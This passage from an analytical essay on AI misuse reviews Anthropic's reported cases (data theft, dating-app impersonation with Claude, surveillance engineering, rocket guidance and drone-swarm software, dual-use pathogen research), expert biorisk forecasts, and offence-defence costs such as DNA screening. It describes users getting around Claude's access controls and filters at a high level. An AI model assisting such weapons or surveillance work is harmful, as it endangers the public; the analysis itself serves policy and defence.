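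The individual cases support the claim that a few people can now do the work of many. Anthropic goes further and concludes from them that "sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers", but none of the following attackers was clearly a novice. Two members of a Chinese-speaking group that targeted about fifty organisations were undergraduates, but they were studying at a school of computer and communication engineering. One had been an intern at a security company and was interviewing for a job in offensive hacking. A French-speaking activist who worked alone stole about 140,000 records that included people's political opinions. The activist had also built a custom scanning tool and, with Claude's help, exploited a previously undocumented flaw in website software.

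In another case, which needed little hacking, a Chinese company ran more than 20 dating apps on which Claude posed as many of the people looking for love. In two weeks of April 2026, over 4,700 invented personalities exchanged messages with at least 25,000 users, who paid to keep talking. Claude wrote about 2.36 million messages, or at most about 94 per user on average. This is ordinary misuse because each victim loses a limited amount of money, but a human staff of normal size could not have kept up so many conversations.

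In a case that affected far more people, a consultant, probably based in Mali's capital, used Claude to do most of the engineering for a surveillance system for the country's intelligence service. The system monitors roughly 25 million SIM cards and can produce a file on any phone number without a court order. Anthropic closed the account, but the system kept running because it uses other models on local computers. This case is harder to classify because limits based on casualties and property damage don't cover this kind of harm, although it could lead to arrests and disappearances.

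### Rockets and drones

The same report describes six operations that used Claude for conventional weapons: three in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen. Four worked on weapons directly, and the other two dealt with procurement and intelligence.

The case that went furthest involved a group in northern Yemen that was working on a guided rocket, a ballistic missile with an intended range of more than 2,000 km, and a third set of missiles. Volz writes in *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* that the context points to the Houthis, the armed movement backed by Iran, although Anthropic does not name them. The group used Claude Code in place of human engineers to write guidance software. It ran several copies of Claude at once with different jobs, such as writing code, checking that code and doing research.

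The group then fired a guided rocket. The test appears to have failed, since the group came back within hours to ask Claude what had gone wrong. Anthropic has no evidence that the group produced a working weapon. It blocked many of the group's requests but not all, and by the time it closed the accounts, the group had built simulation software that works without Claude.

The group asked about a real rocket failure that they had presumably watched, whereas the troubleshooting tests in biology use written questions. Anthropic doesn't report whether Claude found the cause or whether the group fired another rocket.

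A small team in Russia, whose members Anthropic believes were freelancers, tried to build a swarm of attack drones. The software would have let the drones choose their targets, including people, and detonate without a human decision. The team tested it in simulation and loaded code onto real circuit boards, but there is no report that a swarm flew. Its members claimed to have money from the Ministry of Defence and two other Russian funders, but Anthropic could not verify this. The team used eight of its nine accounts only for ordinary freelance work, so a company that looked at each account separately would have found most of them harmless.

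In one of the two Chinese development projects, a user drafted a proposal of more than 200 pages and a specification for a system to stop torpedoes. In the other, a user built about 16 software modules for planning attacks on radar and air defences, and partway through changed the default scenario to 12 targets in Taiwan.

The people in these four cases already had the relevant hardware and knew how to use it. Claude mainly replaced programmers and technical writers they would otherwise have had to find. That can matter a great deal to a group that has rockets but lacks guidance software, though it wouldn't help someone without a rocket. The cases are therefore evidence that Claude can help capable groups, but they provide almost no evidence about novices.

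### The biology cases

People have also asked chatbots about biological weapons more openly. For a Wall Street Journal investigation from July 2026, summarised by Herald Business, experts on biology and terrorism reviewed conversations with ChatGPT. They found some of the answers accurate and simple enough for a person with high school biology to follow. As in the trials of attack plans, the experts judged only text. OpenAI suspended the accounts but did not tell US law enforcement, and no US law required it to. The company says its protections have since become much stronger.

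Anthropic's five cases from 2026 differ in that the users were working scientists. Anthropic withheld their names, institutions and countries, and does not claim that any of them intended harm. The table summarises the cases.

| Research | Claude's help | Reason for concern | Possible benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes that could make the chikungunya virus more harmful | A filter blocked the grant application; Claude later helped edit research documents | Work planned at a military research institute | Vaccines and treatments |
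| How bird flu adapts to mammals | Planning, data analysis and editing over several weeks | A strain that spreads between people could cause a pandemic | Earlier warning of dangerous natural strains |
| How orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox, escape the immune system | A complete grant application in about an hour | The same knowledge could help keep or strengthen that ability | Weakened, safer viruses |
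| A collection of venom toxins and a tool to improve them | Developing the collection and the tool | Some of the toxins can paralyse | Painkillers and antidepressants |
| Redesigned toxins for a national research programme | Research and quarterly progress reports | The researcher wanted the toxins' identities kept vague | Mostly medical aims, as the researcher described them |

The amount of help varied widely. Anthropic describes its contribution to the bird flu project as primarily clerical, partly because its filters had kept the work on older and weaker models. Claude Opus 5 gave much more substantial help with the smallpox-family application, supplying the central hypothesis, the experimental design, the statistical plan and what to do if something failed. This saved a lot of time, since a scientist would normally need far more than an hour for that work, but the laboratory would still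 have had to do the experiments itself.

The requests did not show what the scientists wanted the results for. The research was dual use, so someone developing a vaccine could ask for the same help, in the same words, as someone developing a weapon. A person who intends harm has good reason to describe the work as medicine. Some scientists may not know what their work is for. Anthropic gives the example of Biopreparat, where most of the thousands of researchers believed they were doing basic or defensive science.

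The military institute and the vague progress reports look suspicious, but both could have innocent explanations. Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, told Gounder (2026, *Anthropic report*) that the diseases are current public health threats in parts of the world and that the US military also studies diseases to protect its troops. To judge whether research belonged to a weapons programme, he would look at the scientist's publications, the institution, its funding, and other evidence that the country had such a programme, almost none of which appears in a chat log.

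In all five cases, users got around Anthropic's controls on who can use Claude. This may indicate secrecy, but scientists in countries where Anthropic offers no service would have to do the same for ordinary research. Suppose that one in 1,000 people who ask such questions works on a weapon, and that weapons researchers are twice as likely as others to conceal who they are. Then about two in 1,000 of those who conceal their identity would be working on a weapon, which is double the overall rate but still very low.

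Specialists who read the report before publication were more alarmed. Andrew Weber, a former US assistant secretary of defence, told Volz that the cases were "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using AI. His claim goes further than the evidence, since Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said the company didn't know whether anyone meant to turn the chikungunya research into a weapon. Koblentz's caution seems better justified, although he can't rule out a weapons programme either.

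Anthropic closed accounts without settling the question, because users had broken its rules on where people may use Claude. It also searched 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. The company concludes that filtering individual requests is not enough, and that it should offer its strongest biological abilities only to users whose identity and institution it has checked. This follows from the cases, since the most useful evidence about intent lies outside the conversation.

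### Measured against the legal thresholds

The table compares the cases with the casualty and damage figures in the California and New York laws.

| Case | Known deaths and injuries | Over 50 casualties? | Over $1 billion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Las Vegas explosion | Attacker dead, seven minor injuries | No | No |
| Palm Springs bombing | Attacker dead, others injured | No | No |
| Florida State University shooting | Two dead, several wounded | No | No |
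| Tumbler Ridge shooting | Eight dead, others injured | No | No |
| Espionage and data theft | None reported | No | Not shown |
| Weapons projects | None reported | No | No |
| Biology cases | None reported | No | No |

None of the cases reached the casualty figure, and none is known to have reached the financial one. The ShinyHunters thefts are the hardest to rule out, because Anthropic did not publish the total losses. The theft that affected about 200 businesses would have had to cost them an average of $5 million each to total $1 billion, which is a very high average that nothing in the report supports. Several thefts together might come closer, but under the laws, each incident counts separately.

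The Yemeni missiles probably had the greatest potential to kill. A working missile that hit a crowded building could cause more than 50 casualties. The state laws would still not treat this as a catastrophic risk, because the missile is not a CBRN weapon and a human crew would control it. If catastrophic misuse is defined by the size of the harm, the case may be a near miss.

The absence of a catastrophe so far is only modestly reassuring. If nobody has used a chatbot to cause more than 50 casualties in the roughly four years since ChatGPT came out in November 2022, the 95% upper bound on the rate of such attacks is still about 0.75 a year. For most of that time, people also had much weaker models than those on sale now.

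### The limits of company reports

Anthropic chose which cases to publish, and says they "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel activity it found. The cases can show that a kind of misuse has happened at least once, but not how often it happens.

The cases also leave out any misuse that Anthropic failed to detect. Anthropic points out that people who openly state a harmful purpose are often unsophisticated, so the most careful attackers are probably missing. It found no malicious cyber activity on Fable and Mythos, its most capable models. The safeguards on those models may have worked, or the attackers who got past them may also have been good at hiding.

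Most of the evidence is self-reported. Anthropic judges who was behind an operation, how much Claude helped and how dangerous the result was, and outsiders can rarely check the conversations. The company has reasons both to exaggerate misuse and to play it down. A frightening case makes its models look powerful and its investigators look vigilant, while a case in which Claude made a decisive contribution to a weapon would be embarrassing. Tom Inglesby, who directs the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, credits Anthropic with catching and publishing the biology cases, but Gounder also quotes him warning that all of this was voluntary. Much of the public record therefore depends on Anthropic choosing to keep publishing.

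Anthropic also sees only what people do with Claude. The dating company used other developers' models to rate faces and suggest replies, and the user who planned attacks on air defences also ran a model on a private network. If a group used Claude for small tasks and other models for its most dangerous work, the report would understate the role of AI. The chat logs could also make Claude look more important than it was, because a group might get most of its results from textbooks and experienced colleagues.

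The biggest gap is that nobody knows what these people would have achieved without AI, so the cases can't measure uplift. The 80% to 90% figure for GTG-1002 describes how the group divided its work, not how much better it did than it would have with ordinary hacking tools. Companies can't run a trial with real criminals, but they might learn something from the accounts they close. If a group's thefts slowed sharply after it lost access, and recovered only when it found another model, that would be evidence that AI had made a difference. If the thefts continued at the same pace without any AI, the help had probably been just a convenience.

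## What experts forecast

No AI-assisted catastrophe has happened, so researchers can't calculate the yearly risk from past cases and instead ask people to estimate it. Righetti cites a 2009 paper that calls expert opinion the main way of reducing uncertainty about terrorism, where data are sparse.

A forecasting survey starts with an event that anyone could later check, such as "a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that kills more than 100,000 people." "A biological disaster" would be too vague. Even with the more precise wording, investigators might still disagree about the cause. Forecasters first estimate the event's probability without any special assumptions, which is the *baseline*. They then estimate it again assuming that AI has reached a stated capability, and the difference shows how much they think that capability would matter.

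Researchers usually report the median, or middle answer, so that one extreme answer doesn't dominate. When the probabilities are small, the median and the average can be far apart. If five people answer 0.005%, 0.1%, 0.3%, 1% and 10%, the median is 0.3% but the average is 2.3%. The median is a better summary than the average if the person who said 10% is careless, but a worse one if that person knows something the others don't.

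### The 2025 survey

The best-known forecasts come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, which the institute calls the largest study of expert views on the subject. It surveyed 46 experts and 22 *superforecasters*, people with a record of accurate predictions, in this case about geopolitics. The experts came from leading molecular biology laboratories, a consortium of engineering biologists, workshops on AI and biosecurity, and think tanks. Most had doctorates, and 59% had expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology. The survey ran from December 2024 to February 2025, according to an article on Wish Pittsburgh.

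The event was a human-caused epidemic in 2028 with more than 100,000 deaths. The institute described 13 possible AI capabilities and several protective measures. The table gives the experts' median answers for some of them.

| Assumption | Yearly risk |
|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
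| The same, with AI safeguards and mandatory screening of DNA orders | 0.4% |

A constant risk of 0.3% a year adds up to about 3% over a decade, and 1.5% a year to about 14%. The superforecasters' results were similar, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. This is a little surprising, because the two groups have disagreed before. In 2022 the institute ran a tournament on existential risks with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* discusses why the superforecasters' estimates of catastrophic risks were so much lower. However, according to *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, both groups thought biology was less likely than AI or nuclear weapons to cause a catastrophe.

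In the 2025 survey, the experts thought that safeguards and screening would remove about nine tenths of the risk that AI had added. That estimate assumed that developers would keep the most advanced models closed and protect them against attempts to get around their safeguards, and that major economies would make DNA suppliers check customers and orders. These are demanding conditions, and they are not met in late 2026, since open-weight models score nearly as well as closed ones on several biology tests. The 0.4% is a forecast for a policy that governments could adopt, so it is a poor guide to the risk under present policy.

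Most experts expected the capabilities to arrive between 2030 and 2040. The median respondent in the full study, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, thought AI would not match the top virology team until after 2030. But the institute and SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 had matched such a team by April 2025, about two months after the survey closed. The institute thinks models had probably also reached a second capability, strong performance on long questions about making biological threats.

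A forecaster who says 0.3% overall, and 1.5% if AI matches the virologists, can't think AI has more than a 20% chance of matching them, because 20% of 1.5% is 0.3%. The 0.3% baseline therefore reflects a belief that AI probably wouldn't match them in time. Since it did, anyone who takes the survey at face value should quote 1.5%.

### Forecasts of the laboratory trial

The institute later asked for forecasts it could check within months. Before the results of Active Site's trial were known, it asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict what share of novices would complete the three core tasks. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, compares the median predictions with the result. The last column shows the second figure divided by the first.

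| | Internet only | Internet and AI | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% | 2.25 |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2 |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.33 |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 |

Every group overestimated how many novices would succeed and how much AI would help them. Superforecasters predicted the success rates most accurately, followed by biosecurity experts and then virologists, perhaps because people who do this work every day forget how hard it is for a beginner. However, the virologists predicted the smallest uplift as a ratio, so they may have been better judges of AI than of novices. With only 17 virologists, none of these differences is certain.

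The forecasters' error about the AI group is unlikely to be due to chance. If the true success rate had been the superforecasters' 16%, a group of 77 would have had four or fewer successes only about one time in 250.

The same people also estimated the risk of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. Of the 65 who answered again after learning the result, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 did not change it and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, and from 0.18% to 0.10% among the 15 who had predicted the trial best.

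A small reduction seems about right. The trial was good evidence about novices with mid-2025 models, but a novice in a laboratory is only one route to an outbreak. In Parry and colleagues' survey, "human-caused" also included accidents, which don't depend on whether a chatbot can teach a beginner. In an essay published by METR, one of the trial's senior authors says it was useful that forecasters made their predictions in advance. Without those predictions, people on both sides could have claimed they had expected the result.

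### Other estimates and official assessments

Righetti estimates that strong AI help would raise the chance of a small-group attack from 0.15% to about 1% a year. His estimate covers a narrower range of causes but includes attacks with a lower death toll. Six experts and five superforecasters who reviewed his model gave combined medians of 0.1% without the AI help and 0.6% with it.

The agreement is less informative than it looks because the reviewers had his report, and he had already used data from a forecasting survey to build his model. Medians from a handful of people can also be unstable. The experts' median estimate of yearly risk tripled with AI help, from 0.2% to 0.6%, but their median for expected deaths rose only from 5,000 to 7,000. Expected deaths should also triple if each epidemic is as deadly as before. The medians may have come from different experts.

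Official bodies have mostly avoided numerical forecasts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio and colleagues, is the closest thing to an international assessment. Governments commissioned the series at a summit in Britain in 2023. Twenty-nine nations, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD nominated members of its advisory panel. The more than 100 experts who contributed had full control over the content.

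Bengio and colleagues concluded that AI can help with laboratory instructions and troubleshooting. But according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, they found "substantial uncertainty" about how much this raises the real risk, because making a weapon still involves practical obstacles. They also mention that developers took precautions in 2025 after failing to rule out that AI could help novices, but that failure doesn't show whether the yearly risk is 0.1% or 2%.

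*Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* summarises the April 2026 warning from international experts. The warning was more definite about the direction and cited tasks such as designing pathogens, but the summary gives no probability. In August, Axios' *A convergence of biological risks* (2026) reported that experts still hotly debated how much danger advances in biology pose, including through accidents.

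Some governments rank risks by likelihood and impact. Righetti placed his estimates on a chart adapted from the UK's National Risk Register, the government's public list of major emergencies, and found that strong AI help would move epidemics caused by small groups into a more worrying category. The British government has not endorsed his placement.

The official caution and the survey numbers are compatible. The median answer in Parry and colleagues' first survey was 0.3%, but the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range that can fairly be described as "substantial uncertainty."

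### Weaknesses of the method

People have little practice with probabilities below 1%. Someone who predicts elections can learn from dozens of results, but if 2028 passes without a huge epidemic, forecasters who said 0.3% and 1.5% will both look right. Righetti cites a warning from JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government, that comparing predictions of rare events with the past is little help in judging how accurate the predictions are.

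A forecaster's starting estimate can also depend on a single case. Righetti lists the 1977 "Russian flu" as a possible laboratory accident. If it was one, and it killed more than 100,000 people, a forecaster could count one such epidemic in about 50 years and start from 2% a year before accounting for AI. A forecaster who rejects that explanation might start close to zero.

Forecasters are less certain the further they get from things they can count. The reviewers' typical range spanned a factor of about 10 for the number of people capable of making a virus, about 100 for the chance of an epidemic, and about 1,000 for expected deaths. Some reviewers' 90% ranges did not overlap with each other.

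Forecasters may infer more from a condition than it states. Someone who expects AI to match top virologists after 2030, and is told to assume that it does so by early 2026, may conclude that AI in general is advancing much faster than expected. Their higher forecast then reflects everything else such an AI might be able to do, as well as its performance on the test. Asking about a capability may also suggest that the researchers consider it dangerous. If forecasters make either inference, the rise from 0.3% to 1.5% overstates the effect of the capability itself.

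Biosecurity specialists may also be more worried than other scientists, since people who think a danger is negligible rarely build a career on it or go to workshops about it. The superforecasters provide a partial check, because the institute chose them for their record on other subjects. They gave similar answers in 2025, which suggests that the specialists' greater worry doesn't explain the whole result, although superforecasters may rely on specialists for facts about biology and so share their mistakes. In the trial, the virologists overestimated novices by more than the biosecurity experts did, so an interest in biosecurity can't have been the only source of error.

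### Are the comparisons more reliable?

A natural reply to these criticisms is that comparisons between the forecasts matter more than the percentages themselves. If a forecaster exaggerates every risk threefold, and says 0.9% and 4.5% instead of 0.3% and 1.5%, the second risk is still five times the first. A government deciding whether to require a safeguard may mainly need to know how much it would reduce the risk.

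The reply assumes that people make the same error under both conditions, and in the laboratory trial they didn't. The median forecast was 1.8 times too high for the internet group but more than five times too high for the AI group. Forecasters expected AI to add 15 percentage points to the success rate, while the data leave room for about seven at most. (The trial was too small to rule out the predicted ratio.)

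The virology forecast also matched later estimates poorly. If the experts' answers had been right, estimates should have risen towards 1.5% once a model matched the top team. But when the institute surveyed its second panel, at least four months after o3 had done so, the median was again 0.3%, for a slightly broader event. The panel was made up of different people, and some may not have known about o3, but the most likely explanation is that a high test score seemed less alarming once it had happened and no epidemic had followed. The trial later gave the experts a better reason for doubt, since Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* lists o3 among the models available to participants.

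In the 2025 survey, experts gave a slightly lower risk to an AI that lets half of all non-experts make influenza virus than to one that does well on a troubleshooting test, though the first ought to be more dangerous. The difference is small and may be chance, but experts with a clear sense of the effects probably wouldn't have rated the two about the same.

Forecasts look more consistent when only one quantity changes. Parry and colleagues asked forecasters to imagine new trials with different results. The median forecast of yearly risk was 0.3% if 5% of novices with AI completed the core tasks, 0.7% if 25% did, and 1.3% if 50% did. These answers lie close to a straight line. Each additional percentage point of success adds about 0.02 percentage points of risk, and extending the line to zero success leaves a risk of about 0.2%. This pattern makes sense if part of the risk comes from accidents,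 states and trained biologists. The forecasters were consistent here, but their answers could still be wrong.

The surveys are therefore much better evidence for the direction of an effect than for its size. They are reasonable evidence that most forecasters think novice success in the laboratory would raise the risk, and that safeguards combined with DNA screening would lower it. The claim that an AI matching virologists on a test makes an epidemic five times as likely deserves little weight.

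There is also no simple way to correct for forecasters' past errors, because they underestimated how fast AI's test scores would rise but were too quick to expect it to help in the laboratory. After seeing the trial's results, they predicted that 7% of novices with AI would complete the core tasks if the trial were repeated in 2026, and 11% in 2030. Those numbers may be too low, since 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants in 2025. Another trial could test these predictions far sooner than anyone can test a forecast of an epidemic.

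## What attack and defence cost

Forecasters expect model safeguards and DNA screening to remove most of the risk that AI adds to biology, but a government also needs to know what such defences cost and how easily attackers can overcome them. Researchers compare the two sides using the *offence-defence balance*, meaning how much a defender must spend to cancel a given spending by an attacker. Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, write it as a ratio:

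$$R = \frac{D}{A}$$

*D* is what the defender invests, and *A* is the least an attacker must invest to reach a chosen level of success against that defence. *R* is *D* divided by *A*, so a higher *R* means that attacking is easier. If a bank spends $5 million on security and a gang needs $1 million to get in, *R* is 5.

R depends on the target, the kind of attack and what counts as success, so there is no single balance for AI or even for hacking. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) adds that people also use the term "balance" for the extent of the damage or for how vulnerable a country is to coercion. It concludes that asking which side the balance favours is probably not very useful, since the goal is to push it towards defence either way.

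The ratio also leaves out the harm. Any comparison has to separate what the attacker spends, what the defender spends, and the total harm if the defence fails.

### How more spending can help attackers first and defenders later

A country that builds a wall along half its border gets little protection, because an invader can go round it. Spending twice as much would close the gap and give far more than twice the protection. Garfinkel and Dafoe give the example of France's Maginot Line. It stopped short of the Belgian border, partly because of cost, and Germany invaded through the gap in 1940.

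They find the same pattern in software. A *zero-day* is a flaw that an attacker knows about and the people responsible for the software don't. Suppose a program has N flaws, and the two sides search for them independently. The attacker finds A of them and the defender finds D. The expected number of zero-days is then

$$E[S] = A \times \frac{N - D}{N}$$

where the fraction is the share of flaws that the defender has missed. The table shows what happens in a program with 100 flaws if both sides put in the same effort.

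| Flaws each side finds | Flaws only the attacker knows |
|---|---|
| 10 | 9 |
| 30 | 21 |
| 50 | 25 |
| 70 | 21 |
| 90 | 9 |
| 100 | 0 |

When attackers and defenders each find only a few flaws, they rarely find the same ones, so the attacker can use nearly every flaw it finds. Once each side finds more than half of the flaws, the defender has found so many that the attacker has few left to use. AI that finds flaws has the same effect as extra effort by both sides. Other things being equal, Garfinkel and Dafoe expect it to help attackers at first and defenders in the long run. The shift towards defenders could come sooner if both sides use similar tools, because they would then tend to find the same flaws.

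The model assumes that a flaw becomes harmless as soon as the defender finds it. In practice, somebody has to write a fix, and everyone who uses the software has to install it. The model also assumes that nobody adds new flaws during the search, which is doubtful because programmers and AI systems keep writing new code.

Defenders also reach the turning point at different times. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) is about organisations that lag behind the best in computer security. A defender that invests little probably hasn't found the flaw that an attacker finds. A large technology company might spend enough to get past the turning point, while a small hospital facing the same attackers does not.

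In some contests, more spending on both sides may never help the defender. If 10 missiles attack a ship, and the ship fires one interceptor at each with an 80% chance of hitting, two get through on average. With 100 missiles and 100 interceptors, 20 get through. To change this, the defender would need so many interceptors that they would get in one another's way. Garfinkel and Dafoe think drones might be different, because defensive drones can hover, coordinate and take on several attackers in turn, but they call this far from certain.

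They leave attacks with pathogens to future work, but their reasoning suggests a useful distinction between narrow and broad defences. A vaccine usually protects against one disease, so an attacker can choose another. Clean indoor air and good masks work against almost anything that spreads through the air.

### Biology

How much attackers spend is a poor guide to how much harm they do. Aum Shinrikyo spent millions on biological attacks that seem to have hurt nobody. RANE's *Bioterrorism Sudden Death Overtime* (2007) compares the cult's sarin attack with the 2004 Madrid train bombings. By its count, 11 bags of sarin killed 12 people in Tokyo, while the ten conventional bombs used in Madrid were cheaper and killed 191.

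States have spent much more, but they rarely publish the budgets of secret programmes. According to Finlay, the Soviet biological weapons complex had 60,000 employees. At an illustrative $10,000 per employee, staff alone would have cost $600 million a year.

The person who sent the anthrax letters in 2001 probably spent very little, especially if the Justice Department is right that he used his employer's laboratory. *Evaluation of the Efficacy of Methyl Bromide* puts the cost of the clean-up at about $320 million. Security Magazine's *White Powder Threats Continue to Today* attributes an estimate of the same size to researchers at Concordia University in Montreal, covering tests in 26 buildings and cleaning in seven. That is about $64 million for each of the five known envelopes, not counting medical care, lost work or police time.

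Defence cost far more than the clean-up. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Federal Funding for Biological Weapons Prevention and Defense* (2007), the US government spent or allocated over $40 billion on the biological weapons threat in the years after the attacks of 2001. The Bush administration proposed another $6.77 billion for 2008. The $40 billion is 125 times the clean-up bill, but much of it paid for medicines, disease surveillance and hospital preparedness, which also help against natural outbreaks and attacks much larger than the five envelopes.

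The Heritage Foundation's *Understanding the Bioterrorist Threat* estimates that an anthrax attack would cost between $478 million and $26 billion for every 100,000 people affected. The same range appears in a 1997 study by Kaufmann, Meltzer and Schmid, *The Economic Impact of a Bioterrorist Attack*, but there the low figure is for brucellosis, which is rarely fatal. The study's figure for anthrax is $26 billion, or about $260,000 per person exposed.

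COVID-19, whatever its origin, is a better guide than anthrax to what a contagious weapon could cost, because anthrax does not normally spread from person to person. In an early estimate, *The COVID-19 Pandemic and the $16 Trillion Virus* (2020), the economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers put the cost to the United States alone at $16 trillion, 50,000 times the cost of the anthrax clean-up. About half was lost output, and the rest was the value they placed on deaths and ill health.

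Preparing for such a disease costs much less. In 2022 the World Bank and the World Health Organization estimated that pandemic preparedness, including surveillance, would cost $31.1 billion a year worldwide. A 2021 White House plan asked for $65.3 billion over seven to ten years, or $6.5 billion to $9.3 billion a year. Vaccines were the largest item, at $24.2 billion, and the plan also covered early warning and protective equipment. Lidia Morawska and colleagues argued in *A paradigm shift to combat indoor respiratory infection* (2021) that better ventilation would add less than 1% to the construction cost of a typical building. Improving existing buildings, where most people will spend the next few decades, would cost more.

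### Computing

Finding software flaws used to require scarce experts, but AI has made it cheap. In April 2026 Anthropic's security researchers reported running Claude Mythos Preview about a thousand times on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The runs turned up several dozen flaws, one of them 27 years old. They cost under $20,000 in total, or roughly $500 per flaw if "several dozen" means about 40.

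AI can also write fixes cheaply. DARPA, the US military's research agency, held a contest in which AI systems searched widely used programs for flaws that the organisers had planted. In the August 2025 final, the systems found 54 of the planted flaws and fixed 43, at an average of about $152 per task. They also found 18 real flaws in the programs.

Getting a fix to everyone who needs it costs far more. When Anthropic published its results, more than 99% of the flaws that Mythos Preview had found were still unfixed. Somebody has to confirm that each flaw is real, check that the fix breaks nothing else and release it, and then users have to install it. One US government department spent 33,000 hours responding to a serious flaw in Log4j, a small component inside a huge number of programs, according to the federal Cyber Safety Review Board's 2022 report. At an illustrative $100 an hour, that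 is $3.3 million.

The damage can be large even when a fix exists. Microsoft released a fix two months before the WannaCry ransomware spread around the world in May 2017, but many computers in Britain's National Health Service didn't have it. The British government later estimated that the attack cost the health service £92 million. Organisations have a reason to delay installing updates, because a faulty update can do damage too. In July 2024, an update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers.

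Attackers can also use AI to raise defenders' costs in other ways. The Russian-linked group GTG-20006 had AI rewrite malware that defenders had detected, which in Anthropic's words "inverted the cost back onto defenders". *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) says that an attacker needs only one overlooked flaw, while defenders must deal with them all. This is true of getting in, but the attacker then usually has to get through several more stages unnoticed, and a defender who catches the intruder at any stage can stop the attack.

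### Drones

Analysts at CSIS estimated in 2025 that a Shahed, the long-range attack drone Russia uses against Ukraine, costs about $35,000. A Patriot missile that can shoot one down costs about $4 million, more than 100 times as much. An army that used only Patriots against drones could run out of missiles long before the other side ran out of drones.

Ukraine has since turned to interceptor drones, which cost a few thousand dollars each. If an interceptor costs $3,000 and hits half the time (both numbers are illustrative), shooting down a Shahed takes two on average and costs $6,000, about a sixth of the Shahed's price. The attacker's advantage therefore depended on the defender's choice of weapon as well as the price of drones. The CSIS analysts thought that fewer than one Shahed in ten reached its target, so the attacker would have been paying more than $350,000 per hit.

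The damage varies even more than the prices. Ukraine said the 117 small drones it sent against Russian airfields in June 2025 hit 41 aircraft and did $7 billion in damage, or about $60 million per drone. Independent counts of the aircraft were lower, but even a tenth of the claimed damage would be many times what the drones cost. By contrast, most drones that hit a trench or an empty field do almost no damage.

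### Why a cost ratio alone misleads

A defence is worth buying if it prevents more harm than it costs. The attacker's budget doesn't enter that calculation directly. Suppose attacks that each do $100 billion in damage happen at an average rate of 0.05 a year, and a defence cuts the rate to 0.01. The expected loss falls from $5 billion a year to $1 billion, so the defence is worth up to $4 billion a year. If it costs $3 billion a year and the attacker spends $10,000, the defender spends 300,000 times as much but still saves a net $1 billion a year on average. A defence that cost $6 billion a year would not be worth buying, even if each attack were very expensive for the attacker.

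The rates are hard to know. If both were a tenth as high, the same defence would be worth only $400 million a year. For very large losses, though, even a tiny reduction in risk can justify the spending. The 2021 White House plan, at $9.3 billion a year, would pay for itself if it cut the yearly chance of another $16 trillion pandemic by about 0.06 percentage points. That chance includes natural pandemics, so the plan might be worth the money even if nobody used a biological weapon.

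The attacker's costs still matter because they affect how many people can try and how often, which are both terms in the model of attack rates. But the price of one attempt is less informative than the price of one success. If an attempt costs $1 million and succeeds one time in 100, an attacker spends an average of $100 million per success. AI could lower that figure by making attempts cheaper or more likely to succeed, and a ratio based on the price of materials would reflect only the first change.

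Spending on defence can also change what attackers do. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) models an attacker who wants to make money. As the defender invests more, the attacker at first works harder to keep up, then cuts back when the returns no longer justify the effort, and finally gives up. The paper's term for the level of defence at which the attacker gives up is the "Price of Deterrence". A defender who stopped investing too early could conclude from the rising attacks that security was a waste of money. The model fits ransomware gangs much better than it fits somebody who wants to kill as many people as possible, because that person isn't motivated by profit.

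*You Don't Understand the Offense Defense Balance Pt 1*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects to the idea that a technology has a built-in balance between offence and defence. Missile defences are meant to protect people, but they can make a rival fear that its own deterrent no longer works. The essay attributes peace mainly to statecraft. It accepts that biotechnology is partly an exception, which seems right because governments can negotiate with each other over missiles but not with an unknown person working alone. Defences against that person have to work without his cooperation.

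### Screening DNA orders

Companies that make DNA to order compare each requested sequence with a database of dangerous ones. If a sequence matches, staff find out who the customer is and whether the purpose is legitimate. Screening happens when a design on a computer becomes physical material, so it can stop a project whichever AI model gave the advice.

In a study published in *Science* in October 2025, a team led by Microsoft used AI tools to redesign toxins and other dangerous proteins on a computer. DNA suppliers' screening software missed many of the redesigned versions. Before publishing, the team told the suppliers and the makers of the software, who updated it. The updated software caught, on average, about 97% of the designs the researchers thought most likely to still work. The team did not make any of the toxins, so nobody knows how many of the missed 3% would have been harmful.

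Once someone had found the gap that the study describes, a software update closed most of it, which is cheap compared with almost anything else in biodefence. But the people who found it wanted to fix it, and screening can't detect a danger that its designers haven't thought of. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* reports a similar warning from NIST, the US standards agency, that current tools might not detect new AI-designed sequences of concern. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports that researchers from several universities gave the same warning in 2026.

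The larger weakness is that not every supplier screened when the Frontier Model Forum wrote its overview of safeguards, and the law did not require them to. Requiring all suppliers to screen would probably do more good than raising the detection rate from 97% to 99% at those that already do. Screening also does not stop people who already have a dangerous organism, as the sender of the anthrax letters did.

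### Safeguards on models and access for vetted users

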